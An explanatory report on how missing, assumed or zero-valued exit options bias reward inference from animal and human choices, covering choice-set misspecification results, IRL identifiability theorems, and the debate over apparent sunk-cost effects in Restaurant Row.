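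Suppose an animal can enter a test box or decline to. Both choices have a reward of 0. Inside, the animal can work, which is worth −2, or leave through a second door into a comfortable nest, which is worth 2. Either action ends the trial. At β = γ = 1, the value of being inside is ln(e⁻² + e²) = 2.02. The animal therefore enters 88% of the time, and once inside it leaves 98% of the time.

The researcher's model has no exit, and the researcher deletes each record of leaving but keeps the record of entering before it. The data now appear to show an animal that enters 88% of the time and then always works. To match that rate, entering must be worth 2.02, including the value of what follows. If the researcher already knows that working is worth −2, the immediate reward for entering must be 4.02. The formula gives the same answer, since −ln(1 − 0.982) = 4.02. The researcher infers that the animal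 strongly likes entering the box, although it entered to reach the nest.

Cao and colleagues' result implies that the same choices also fit other rewards. If the researcher instead assumes that entering has a reward of 0, working must have a reward of 2.02, and the animal appears to enjoy work that it avoids 98% of the time. In general, the researcher can end up assigning the bonus either to the actions that lead to the exit or to the other actions available alongside the exit, depending on which numbers are fixed in advance.

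The size of the bonus also depends on the behavioural model. Some methods, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, apply the softmax rule to values calculated with a plain maximum. Omitting the exit then changes the value of a state only if leaving was the best option there. In the example it was, so the inferred reward for entering is 4.00, almost the same as before. But omitting an exit that the animal takes 5% of the time because of noise produces no bonus.

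### An exit that the animal does not have

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and list an exit that does not exist. Suppose a restrained animal continues a task for 1,000 steps because it cannot leave, but the model includes leaving as an option with a value of 0. For the softmax rule to predict only one exit in 1,000 steps at β = 1, continuing must have a value of ln 999, or about 6.9.

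The data set a rough lower limit on the value of continuing, but no upper limit. A higher value makes a record with no exits more likely, so the fit keeps improving as the value rises, and the final estimate depends on the researcher's prior assumptions or on a limit in the software. A value of 5.8 would still give a 5% chance of seeing no exits, but values well below that conflict with the data.

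The reward for each step can be much smaller than the value of continuing, which includes rewards from all later steps. If continuing always leads back to the same state, a value of 6.9 corresponds to a reward of 0.69 per step at γ = 0.9, or 0.07 at γ = 0.99. Both rewards are positive, even if the restrained animal dislikes the whole task. If the exit were correctly removed from the list of available actions, any reward would fit the animal's behaviour.

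An exit that the animal has not noticed causes the same problem. Most of the pigeons that could peck an escape key to start a new trial hardly used it. If they did not understand what the key did, a model that treats it as a known option will overestimate how much they valued continuing the trial.

Missing and assumed exits can therefore both make staying in a task look more attractive than it is, and the second kind of mistake needs no unusual behaviour from the animal. (*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors of both kinds with simulated choices.)

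### Fixing the value of leaving at zero

A researcher who includes the right exit among the possible actions must still choose a reward for it. Economists often set the reward of one action, the anchor, to zero, as Rust did in his 1987 model of engine replacement. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the alternative of making the rewards in each state sum to zero, which fixes their average without using any one action as the standard.

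In the test-box example, the researcher has three rewards to infer and only two independent choice probabilities. Setting any one of the rewards to zero determines the others:

| Assumption | Entering | Working | Leaving | Enters if the front door opens half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering is worth 0 (true) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 73% |
| Leaving is worth 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 88% |
| Working is worth 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 50% |

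All three sets of rewards predict that the animal enters 88% of the time in the original task and leaves 98% of the time once inside. Their predictions differ when the experimenter changes the front door so that an attempt to enter succeeds only half the time and a failed attempt ends the trial. An animal that wants the nest should then try less often. If the researcher has assumed that leaving is worth nothing, the inferred rewards instead describe an animal that likes to enter, and its predicted behaviour hardly changes.

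Economists have the same difficulty with firms. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a result by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki for models in which a firm decides when to enter and leave a market. The firm's choices alone are not enough to separate the cost of entry, the fixed cost of operating and the amount the firm recovers when it closes, so applied studies assume that one of the three is zero. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites work by Kalouptsidi that avoided this assumption by using outside data on entry costs and scrap values. Similarly, an animal researcher could run a separate test of how hard the animal will work to reach the place the exit leads to.

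Setting the reward for leaving to zero is sometimes reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, who could stop for good at any episode. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping, and the value of everything after it, to zero, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. They were assuming that a reader who gives up the series neither gains nor loses anything further from it. That assumption is harder to defend for a rat that leaves a lever for a nest, or for a monkey that has to spend time catching the next target.

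Software can also hide the assumption. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined methods in which a machine learns to copy demonstrations. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the machine's own behaviour, and the machine is rewarded for behaviour that the classifier takes for a demonstration. Most of these methods gave zero reward after an episode ended. The machine therefore gained by staying in the episode if the reward formula could produce only positive numbers, and by ending it early if the formula could produce only negative ones, whatever the demonstrations had shown.

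In their simplest example, the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The machine can also go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first step before finishing. With γ = 0.99, this detour is worse than the direct path only if the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. For an ideal classifier, they calculate that the first step's reward is about 63% of the last step's, so the machine does better by taking the detour.

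They treated the ended state as a separate state and learned a reward for it. If an animal receives r_end for every step after it leaves, and no reward for leaving itself, then leaving is worth γ r_end/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a nest worth 2 in total has an r_end of about 0.22 per step.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such algorithms, includes two small tasks based on this example. A machine can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Each step gives a reward of 1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does well when the step reward is negative and badly when it is positive, so testing only one task could make a biased algorithm look accurate. Similarly, a reward model that reproduces an animal's persistence may do so because its rewards are all positive until a zero at the end.

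### Three ways to record an exit

The exit is often missing because the data file doesn't record it as an exit. When an animal stops working partway through a trial, a researcher may drop the event or record it as idleness or an error. The effect of dropping the event depends on how much of the trial is dropped with it.

In the test-box example, the animal would decline 1,173 times in 10,000 opportunities, enter and work 159 times, and enter and leave 8,668 times. Deleting only the moment of leaving keeps all 8,827 entries and produces the inferred reward of 4.02. Deleting each abandoned trial completely leaves 159 entries out of 1,332 opportunities, or 12%. The value of entering, including the work that follows, is then ln(159/1,173) = −2.00. Since working is worth −2, the inferred reward for entering itself is 0, which is correct.

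The complete deletion recovers the right reward because, with no discounting and no chance events, the probability of a whole path rises exponentially with its total reward, as it does for Ziebart and colleagues' three routes, so removing some paths leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. But the model still has no exit, so it predicts that the animal will enter 12% of the time, when in the actual task it enters 88% of the time.

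The method becomes unreliable when the task involves discounting or chance. Let h(s) be the probability that the animal goes on from state s to finish without leaving. If the researcher deletes every abandoned trial but uses the task's true transitions, the inferred reward differs from the real one by

(1/β) {ln E[h(s′)] − γ E[ln h(s′)]}

With γ = 0.9, the inferred reward for entering the test box would be 0.40 too low. If γ = 1 and the animal is equally likely to enter an easy trial, which it always finishes, or a hard one, which it finishes 2% of the time, the inferred reward for entering would be 1.28 too high. Deleting only the moments of leaving would make this reward 1.96 too high.

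Recording an exit as idleness keeps the event in the data, but the inferred reward then depends on what the model allows an idle animal to do next. If idling ends the trial and has a reward of 0, the inferred rewards are those in the second row of the earlier table, 2 for entering and −4 for working. If idling leaves the animal in the trial, the model still allows it to work later, although the real animal gave up that chance by leaving.

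If an animal finishes a task worth 5 half the time and leaves the other half, then at β = 1 leaving must also be worth 5. But if the researcher records each exit as one idle step inside the trial, with γ = 0.9, the value of idling includes a discounted future value of 0.9 × (5 + ln 2) = 5.12. The inferred immediate reward for idling is then 5 − 5.12 = −0.12, so leaving looks like a slightly unpleasant pause even though it was worth as much as finishing the task. The mistake can be worse in a task that consists of waiting. A mouse that walks away from a spout after 10 seconds of a 30-second trial could be recorded as having waited for all 30.

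Some models treat waiting and leaving as separate actions. In *Serialized-Content Example*, from the documentation of the software package econirl, simulated readers can pay to read on, wait for free and keep their place, or leave the series permanently.

An exit recorded as an error looks like a failure of ability or attention. If the researcher treats each exit from the test box as a failed attempt to work, the animal again appears to choose work every time, and the inferred reward for entering is 4.02. If the researcher instead counts exits as wrong answers, the model treats a real preference for leaving as noise. For the rat with two levers, adding the 30% of exits to the 7% of poor choices gives 63% correct and 37% wrong. The estimated difference in value falls from 2.20 to ln(63/37) = 0.53. If the rewards were fixed in advance, the estimate of β would fall to about a quarter of its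 correct value. The rat would seem to have trouble telling the levers apart, although it chose the better one in 90% of the trials in which it pressed a lever.

The table shows what a researcher would predict, from each record of the test-box data, that the animal would do if the experimenter locked the door to the nest. The animal would actually then enter 12% of the time.

| Record of the exit | Reward for entering | Reward for working | Predicted entry with the nest door locked |
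|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of leaving deleted | 4.02 | −2 | 88% |
| Whole abandoned trial deleted | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Idleness that ends the trial, worth 0 | 2 | −4 | 12% |
| Failed attempt to work | 4.02 | −2 | 88% |

Recording idleness gives a correct prediction here because locking the door removes one option without changing where the other options lead. The same rewards gave a poor prediction when the front door became unreliable.

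### When doing nothing has a value

An animal that does nothing may be inattentive, or it may prefer to do nothing. In *Non-action Learning* (2020), Tanimoto, Kondo and colleagues studied 21 mice in a task where inaction was the only way to opt out. They held each mouse's head in place so it could not leave, and played one of two tones. If the mouse pulled a lever within a second, it sometimes received a drop of water. If it did not pull, it received neither water nor punishment, and another tone followed a few seconds later.

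For 13 of the mice, a pull produced water 70% of the time after one tone and 30% after the other. For the remaining eight, the chances were 30% and 10%. Every pull had produced water during earlier training, when the mice pulled after more than 90% of the tones. By the end of the experiment, mice in the first group pulled after fewer than 25% of the tones that signalled a 30% chance, while mice in the second group pulled after more than 80% of such tones. These levels come partly from the design, because the researchers analysed mice that had reached them and used them to define each mouse's last session. But the two groups did learn opposite responses to the same 30% chance of water.

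Skipping the worse tone did not bring the mice more water. One group earned 2.66 drops per minute in the last session, compared with 2.74 in the first, and the other earned 1.30 in both. Tanimoto and colleagues suggest that inaction had a "covert reward", which could include saving effort and avoiding the disappointment of an unrewarded pull.

They tested this idea with learning models. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moved a fraction of the way towards the outcome, and the softmax rule turned the values into a probability of pulling. In the simplest model, inaction was always worth 0. A pull could produce water but nothing bad, so its value could never fall below 0, nor the predicted rate of pulling below 50%. The model therefore could not reproduce the mice's response to the worse tone.

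The researchers could correct this by adding a penalty for each pull or a covert reward for each decision not to pull. For a single choice between fixed values, the two corrections are equivalent, because only the difference between the options matters. They had different effects in these models because the models included forgetting, which made the value of an unchosen option decay towards 0. When a mouse stopped pulling, the negative value of a pull gradually faded, and for about half of the mice the model with a penalty drifted back towards a 50% chance of pulling. The model with a covert reward did not, because each decision not to pull renewed the value of inaction.

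Models with both forgetting and a covert reward fitted best for 20 of the 21 mice by one standard measure and for all 21 by another. The evidence for a separate value of inaction depends on the assumption that forgotten values decay to 0. Tanimoto and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the cost model a constant bias against pulling. The bias kept the predicted rate below 50%, but the model still fitted less well.

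Their estimates also show how much the value of inaction matters. In the group with chances of 70% and 30%, a drop of water was worth 5.57 on average and the covert reward for inaction 2.67, so a pull with a 30% chance of water was worth about 1.67. Ignoring forgetting, the softmax rule gives a 27% chance of pulling with these values. If inaction were worth 0 and water the same as before, the chance would be 84%. A researcher who deleted the trials without a pull could not estimate either value, because only pulls would remain. One who scored those trials as errors would see the error rate after the worse tone rise from about 9% to more than 75%, as if the mice had forgotten the task.

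In the other group, the covert reward was similar, at 3.17, but the same drop of water was worth 13.60, more than twice as much. Tanimoto and colleagues suggest that water is more valuable to a mouse when it is scarce. The mice may also have judged each tone by comparison with the other. The model didn't include this comparison, so its effect would have been counted in the estimated value of water. The researchers tried models with such a comparison, and these fitted less well than those with a covert reward, but none of the 20 models they list included both.

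The value of inaction probably also changed during a session. In the group with the higher chances of water, the mice pulled after 61% of tones early in a session, 54% in the middle and 25% late, when they had already drunk most of their water. Tanimoto and colleagues fitted their models only to the middle part, to exclude periods when motivation might have been unusually high or low, so their estimates leave out the late part, when the mice most often chose to do nothing.

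## Which errors in the choice set do most harm

A missing exit and an assumed exit can both make an animal seem keener on a task than it is, but some errors in a choice set do far more damage than others. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan compared several kinds of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They simulated people, rather than animals, demonstrating a task to a robot, but the robot inferred the person's reward with the same softmax rule.

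In their first example, a shop sells peanuts in a cheap, plain pack and an expensive, flashy one that contains fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If the robot's model includes both packs, the robot will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The cheap pack is an assumed option because it is in the robot's choice set but not the shopper's.

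### Five kinds of wrong list

Freedman and colleagues label each kind of error with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could have chosen the best option across both lists, and B if that option is only on the robot's list. The number is 1 if the robot's list leaves options out, 2 if it adds some, and 3 if it does both. B1 is impossible because a list with nothing added cannot contain an option that the person lacks.

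In this invented example, a rat can reach the same food by ramps of different heights, and it dislikes climbing. The researcher initially thinks it equally likely that each centimetre of climbing is worth −0.1 or +0.1. The rat takes a 30 cm ramp. The last two columns show how strongly the researcher should then believe that the rat dislikes climbing, with β = 1.

| Class | Real ramps (cm) | Ramps in the model (cm) | Belief using the real list | Belief using the model's list |
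|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30, 40 | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| A2 | 30 | 30, 40 | 50% | 73% |
| A3 | 30, 40 | 30, 50 | 73% | 88% |
| B2 | 30, 40 | 20, 30, 40 | 73% | 50% |
| B3 | 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 73% | 27% |

In the A2 row, the researcher moves towards the right answer by luck, because they think the rat rejected a ramp that was not there. In the B3 row, the rat took the lower of its two ramps, but the researcher thinks it took the higher. If the rat made the same choice five times, the researcher would be 99% sure that it liked climbing.

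### What the simulations found

Freedman and colleagues used four gridworlds, which are simulated environments made of squares, here 20 by 20. Each square had an amount of lava between 0 and 1. A route began in the upper-left corner and ended at a goal in the lower-right corner or after 35 steps. The reward combined a fixed weight of 2 for the goal with two weights that the robot had to infer, one for lava and one for each step.

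For each class of error, they drew six pairs of choice sets at random in each gridworld, or 24 pairs in total. Each option was a whole route that would be the best one under some reward. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their real choice set. The researchers then calculated what the robot would infer from that route using the real choice set and using the wrong one.

They compared the two results by entropy change and regret. Entropy measures how widely a belief spreads over the possible rewards. The entropy change is the entropy of the belief based on the real list minus that of the belief based on the wrong list, so a positive change means the wrong list makes the robot overconfident. Regret is how much of the person's real reward the robot loses by acting on the belief from the wrong list. It is negative when the wrong list happens to lead to better actions.

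| Class | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Overconfident (mean entropy change +0.256) | 0.04 |
| A2 | Underconfident (mean entropy change −0.256) | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | No clear direction | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad cases. The worst had a regret of 24.7, compared with a maximum of 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. That case accounts for half of the B3 total. Without it, the mean would be about 1.07, still well above the other classes, but 24 cases are too few to give a precise average. The evidence for the small benefit in A2 is even weaker, since regret in that class had a standard deviation of 0.49.

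A1 does not always lead to overconfidence. In the A1 row of the ramp example, removing the only alternative leaves the researcher with no evidence. If the rat instead has two identical 30 cm ramps and one 40 cm ramp, taking one of the lower ramps implies a 67% probability that it dislikes climbing. A researcher who lists only one of the lower ramps will put that probability too high, at 73%. Routes across a gridworld often overlap, so many of the options missing from the robot's lists may have been near-duplicates of the chosen one.

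### Why some errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, because swapping the real list and the model's list turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the regret from such errors averages zero if each pair of lists is equally likely to occur either way round and the person makes the same choice from both lists.

In the proof, the person makes the same choice whichever list is correct, so the robot's behaviour depends only on the list in its model. If using list X when list Y is correct loses some amount of reward, then using Y when X is correct gains the same amount. The two mistakes are equally likely, so the loss and the gain cancel on average.

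Neither condition fits exits well. Researchers are probably more likely to leave an exit out of a model than to invent one, so omissions and inventions will not come in balanced pairs. An animal that leaves when it can must do something else when it cannot, so its choice depends on the list of available actions. Even where both conditions hold, the theorem concerns an average over many errors, so a single study that uses the wrong list can still reach a wrong result.

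### How a choice can support the opposite conclusion

The softmax rule treats a choice as evidence that the chosen option is better than the others on the list. In the A classes of these simulations, the chosen route is the best one on the robot's list. In B2, the robot's list includes everything the person turned down, so it contains at least one worse route unless the person had only one option. In B3, the list can omit all the worse routes and include better ones that the person never had, in which case the choice looks like a preference for the worst route on the list.

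Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a person who wants a short route with little lava has two poor options and chooses the one with slightly less lava. In the B2 version, the robot's list of options also includes some shorter routes with the same amount of lava, so the robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long routes. In the B3 version, the chosen route is the longest on the robot's list and has the most lava, so the robot wrongly infers that the person wants a longer route and more lava.

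### Where exits fit

An exit that is missing from the model belongs to A1 if the animal is better off staying. If the animal is better off leaving, the best option is only on the animal's list, so the classification does not cover it. Freedman and colleagues leave this case out because the person would choose the missing option, which is impossible under the robot's model. They suggest that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. They exclude all other cases in which the person's choice is not on the robot's list for the same reason.

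If the model has no exit option, a researcher who observes an exit should realise that the choice set is wrong, unless they have already deleted the exits from the data or recorded them as errors or idleness. The five classes therefore cover a missing exit only when the animal did not use it, which excludes the test-box animal because it almost always left once it was inside.

Omitting exits from the choice set can also remove many options at once. Each option in the gridworlds is a whole route, so if an animal could leave at ten points in a trial, the choice set is missing at least ten routes, one ending at each point.

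An assumed exit belongs to A2 if the animal would not have used it, and to B2 if it would. The restrained animal that seemed to value a task because it never left is an example of B2. Freedman and colleagues tested a similar case in a fifth gridworld. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot's list of possible routes also included one that avoided the lava completely but did not end at the goal. The best route the person considered was long and went through lava. The robot formed an underconfident belief from this demonstration, with an entropy change of −0.614, and its regret was 0.666. The same could happen with an animal that has not discovered that it can stop early.

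A B3 error can arise if the researcher adds an exit and overlooks a penalty for refusing to work. Suppose a restrained mouse can work, which is worth −1, or refuse and receive a puff of air in the face, which is worth −3. At β = 1, it works in 88% of trials. If the researcher records each refusal as a rest worth 0, they will infer that working is worth +2. They would then conclude that the mouse prefers work to rest, when it only prefers work to the air puff.

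### What Skalse and Abate prove

The simulations show how often certain errors caused harm in one setting, but a theorem can establish whether a method is safe in every setting of a given kind. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out when a researcher with unlimited data can use the wrong behavioural model and still infer a good enough reward.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. They used two standards for the inferred reward. Under the stricter one, it must rank all policies in the same order as the real reward does. Under the looser one, it only has to make the same policies optimal.

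A model that applies softmax to ordinary values meets the looser standard if the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This model and the one based on the soft Bellman equations meet the stricter standard only if the sole error is in β (or its equivalent in the soft Bellman model). The model of perfect optimality meets neither standard under any error.

A persistent animal can violate the condition for the looser standard. If leaving is better but the animal stays 60% of the time, the inferred reward will make staying the best action.

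None of the three models meets even the looser standard if the discount factor or the transition function is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct value is not guaranteed to lead to nearly correct policies. In 2023, they had thought it presumably would. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in reverse. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor or the transitions, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the real one.

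In one of their examples, an agent can go straight to a destination or stop at a checkpoint on the way. Suppose the researcher adds 0.9x to the reward for reaching the checkpoint and subtracts x from the reward for the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel and the agent behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.89, stopping at the checkpoint gains an extra 0.01x, which is 1 if x is 100 and 10 if x is 1,000. The agent's choices do not limit x, so this small difference in discounting can reverse any preference.

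In a second example, an agent on a slippery floor tries to move right but goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal move (the numbers are invented). No record of behaviour on the slippery floor could distinguish these two sets of rewards, but on a dry floor, where the agent always goes straight, the first encourages it to move right and the second discourages it.

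These theorems describe the worst case, so a single bad reward is enough to rule out a guarantee. Restricting the possible rewards can help. The 2023 paper notes that if only one transition in the whole task has a reward, an error in the discount factor may do no harm. A researcher who assumes that only the delivery of water matters to an animal makes a similar restriction, but also assumes that leaving is worth nothing. Practical results can be better than the worst case. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

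### Is a missing exit a wrong transition function?

Skalse and Abate assume that the real agent and the researcher's model have the same actions. They also exclude behaviour that the model could never produce. Their theorems therefore do not apply directly to a missing exit, but they might apply if the exit is kept in the model's list of actions and its absence is described as an error in the transitions.

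Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a convention that would allow this. When the available actions differ between states, they give each state a default action and treat every unavailable action as equivalent to it. A model without an exit could then include a "leave" action with the same effect as continuing to work. They do not apply the convention to missing exits, so the following test is original.

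The idea works if the record keeps each exit as a separate action but the model gives it the wrong consequences, as happens when a researcher records leaving as a pause within the trial. The 2024 theorem on wrong transitions covers this case, and even one wrong transition removes the guarantee.

This does not work if the researcher deletes the exits. In the test-box example, working and leaving both end the trial, so giving "leave" the same consequences as "work" does not change any transition, but deleting the exits raised the inferred reward for entering from 0 to 4.02. Including "leave" as an exact copy of "work" with the same reward does not help either, because the log-sum then counts work twice and the inferred reward for entering is still 3.33.

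A deleted exit is better treated as an error in the behavioural model. By the missing-exit formula from the previous section, the remaining recorded choices are exactly those of an animal with no exit and rewards r(s,a) + γ E[u(s′)], where u(s) = −(1/β) ln(1 − p(s)) and p(s) is the probability of leaving from state s. For the soft Bellman model, Skalse and Abate's 2024 results imply that the error in the inferred reward is the distance between r and this altered reward.

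In the test-box example, that distance is 1, the largest possible. With the nest door locked, the animal does better the less often it enters the box, but its inferred reward increases the more often it enters. Omitting an exit from the list can therefore reverse a preference completely, as a B3 error can, even if the rest of the list is correct.

The omission is harmless in some tasks. Adding γ E[u(s′)] to each reward has the same effect on behaviour as adding u(s) to every action in state s, because the two differ only by a potential-based change. If the animal is equally likely to leave from every state, u(s) is constant, and adding it to every reward does not change the ranking of policies in a task that would otherwise continue forever. In a task with trials that end, adding it favours longer trials.

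This all assumes that an exit cannot make a situation worse for the animal, which may be false if the animal discounts hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away is weighted by, for example, 1/(1 + t) instead of γ^t. The 2025 paper cites evidence that this describes humans and other animals better. In its main example, an agent can join a gym for −1, exercise for −16 and then receive a benefit of 30, but it can also go home before joining or before exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, the rest is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

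An agent that foresees this does not join. It would join if it could not go home afterwards, because joining would then commit it to exercising. A researcher whose model omits the later exit would therefore expect the agent to join and, when it does not, would infer too low a reward for joining. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the test-box example. Skalse and Abate also show that IRL generally cannot determine even the best policy for agents that do not discount exponentially.

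### When an exit can safely be worth zero

Rawat and Rust credit Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that choices alone do not determine the rewards. For this reason, economists often set the value of an exit to zero. Rawat and Rust also cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who found that some predictions about new conditions are correct even if the assumed value is wrong, while others are not. A short derivation, original in this form, shows why.

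Let e(s) be the real value of leaving from state s, including everything that follows, with e(s) = 0 in states where the model does not fix the value of an exit. If the researcher sets the value of leaving to zero, the inferred reward for any other action is

r₀(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[e(s′)] − e(s)

This is another potential-based change, so the model still fits the original behaviour perfectly. But if the experimenter changes the transitions, the model predicts behaviour as though each action had an extra reward of

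γ (E_old[e(s′)] − E_new[e(s′)])

E_old and E_new are averages under the old and new transitions. In the test-box example, leaving is worth 2, and the faulty front door halves the animal's chance of getting inside. The extra reward for trying to enter is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, which is why the model predicted that the animal would try to enter 88% of the time when the correct figure was 73%.

The extra reward is zero if the experimenter only removes an action or adds a known amount to a reward. Suppose the experimenter locks the nest door and makes the work more pleasant by 1 unit. The real animal then enters 27% of the time, and the model with a zero exit value predicts the same. If the experimenter instead halves the unpleasantness of the work, the real animal still enters 27% of the time, because both changes raise its reward for working from −2 to −1. But the model's estimate of that reward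 was −4, and halving it gives −2, so the model predicts that the animal will enter 50% of the time. Setting the exit value to zero is therefore safe for predicting the effect of a fixed bonus, but not of a percentage change in a reward.

Changes in the transitions are also harmless if leaving is worth the same in every state and the task continues until the animal leaves. These conditions could roughly hold for an animal foraging in a food patch it can leave at any time for the same surroundings, but not for a trial that ends by itself. By the same reasoning, the models of firms that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki studied can predict the effect of a fixed market-entry subsidy even if the amount a firm recovers when it closes is wrongly set to zero. They can also predict the effect of a change in how demand varies, if the amount a firm actually recovers does not depend on demand.

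Choosing a different anchor would still require outside information. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show that a researcher can instead use a policy known to have an average reward of zero in every state. For an animal, this may be no easier to establish than the value of leaving.

Even rough information about the exit can limit the error. The extra reward is at most γ times the range of e(s) times the largest probability that the change in transitions moves from some outcomes to others. In the test-box example, e(s) ranges from 0 to 2 and the change moves a probability of 0.5, so the limit is 1, which the error reaches. Skalse and Abate's checkpoint example works in a similar way, with x in place of e(s), and their result is so pessimistic because nothing limits x. An experimenter can set a limit on e(s) by measuring how hard an animal will work to leave.

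## Noise, uncertainty and the sunk-cost dispute

A model can include the option to leave and value it correctly, but still be wrong about how the animal uses it. An animal may be more willing to wait on some trials than others, or it may not know whether a reward is still coming. If the model leaves out this variation or uncertainty, the animal can appear to stay because of the time it has already spent waiting. Two groups of researchers disagree about whether this explains an apparent sunk cost effect in mice, rats and humans.

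### The same wait ahead, after different waits behind

In *Sensitivity to "Sunk Costs" in Mice, Rats, and Humans*, Sweis, Abram and colleagues (2018) tested all three species on versions of one task. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) describes the task in detail. In the rodent version, called Restaurant Row, a mouse or rat runs round a track with four feeding sites, each with its own flavour of food. In a later experiment, reported in *Differential processing of decision information in subregions of rodent medial prefrontal cortex*, rats had an hour a day to collect cherry, banana, chocolate and plain pellets.

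When the animal enters a site's offer zone, the pitch of a tone indicates how long it would have to wait for the reward, which varies at random between 1 and 30 seconds. The animal can skip the offer and go to the next site, or enter a wait zone. The countdown starts only when it enters the wait zone. It can quit the wait zone at any moment, but it then loses the offer. In the human version, Web-Surf, people wait for short videos from four galleries while a download bar shows the time left. Time is limited in both versions, so a long wait for one reward leaves less time for others.

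Suppose a rat accepts a 15-second offer and waits 5 seconds, and on another occasion accepts a 25-second offer and waits 15. Both times, it must wait 10 more seconds for the same food. Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and humans were more likely to stay to the end if they had already waited longer, and concluded that all three species were sensitive to sunk costs. Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, although it used up the session just as fast.

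### How varying willingness produces the same pattern

The comparison includes only trials that the animal has not yet abandoned. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argued that this selection alone could produce the apparent sunk-cost effect, and that Watzek and Brosnan's similar analysis of monkeys may have the same weakness.

In a hypothetical example, a mouse is keen in half of its trials and reluctant in the other half. It has a 1% chance of quitting in each second when keen and a 10% chance when reluctant. Neither chance depends on how long the mouse has waited or how much longer it must wait.

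| Time already waited | Share of surviving trials in which the mouse is keen | Chance of waiting another 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 63% |
| 5 s | 62% | 69% |
| 15 s | 81% | 80% |

After 15 seconds, most of the trials in which the animal was reluctant to stay have ended. The average chance of staying is therefore higher among the remaining trials, although it did not change within any single trial. This is a form of attrition bias, which also occurs in clinical trials when patients drop out of the treatment groups at different rates.

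Ott and colleagues built a more detailed model of the restaurant task. On each trial, the simulated animal starts with a willingness to wait, W, measured in seconds:

W₀ = h + N_choice

Here h is the animal's usual limit, which they set at 18 seconds, and N_choice is random noise with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The animal accepts an offer of O seconds if W₀ is greater than O. While it waits, its willingness drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds for each step of one second:

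W_{t+1} = W_t + N_drift

In the model, the animal quits if W_t falls below the remaining wait, O − t. In a million simulated trials, the animal was more likely to finish waiting if it had already waited longer, as in the experiments.

Part of the selection happens when the animal accepts an offer. By this report's calculation, it accepts 73% of 15-second offers but only 8% of 25-second offers, and its starting willingness to wait, W, averages 20.3 seconds in the accepted 15-second trials and 27.3 seconds in the accepted 25-second trials. With 10 seconds left, it quits either kind of trial if W is below 10, so W usually has to fall further in the 25-second trials before the animal quits. Drift adds to the selection during the wait, because trials in which W drifts down tend to end, and W has usually drifted up in those that continue.

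The time already spent does not affect the decision. If two trials have the same current W and the same time left, the animal is equally likely to finish either, however long it has waited. The difference appears only because the researcher cannot observe W and compares trials using just the time left.

The simulated animal is rational in a limited sense. As Ott and colleagues acknowledge, a perfect decision maker would not accept a guaranteed reward and then abandon it without learning anything new. All three species sometimes did this, so any account of their behaviour must include some variation in willingness to wait. The model also predicts two patterns that appear in the data. Animals quit mostly early in a wait, and the apparent sunk-cost effect grows with the time waited.

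### The reply

In *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans* (2021), Redish, Sweis and colleagues rejected the model because its predictions did not match results from several variants of the task. In 2022, Redish and colleagues agreed that it reproduces the main pattern but denied that attrition was the reason.

In one of the simulations, the animal accepted every offer, and the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as strong as before. But an animal that accepts an offer longer than it is willing to wait will quit almost at once, so this change mostly moves the selection from the offer zone to the first moments of the wait zone. It also adds many early quits to the baseline, which makes the later trials look more persistent by comparison.

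Redish and colleagues also ran the model with 36 combinations of the two noise levels and found that the size of the effect was not linearly related to attrition. They measured attrition as the rise in starting willingness, W₀, among trials that lasted longer. This measure leaves out selection on later drift, which Ott and colleagues had identified as a separate cause. Drift produces the effect even if W₀ is the same in every trial, and in the 36 simulations the effect depended strongly on the amount of drift.

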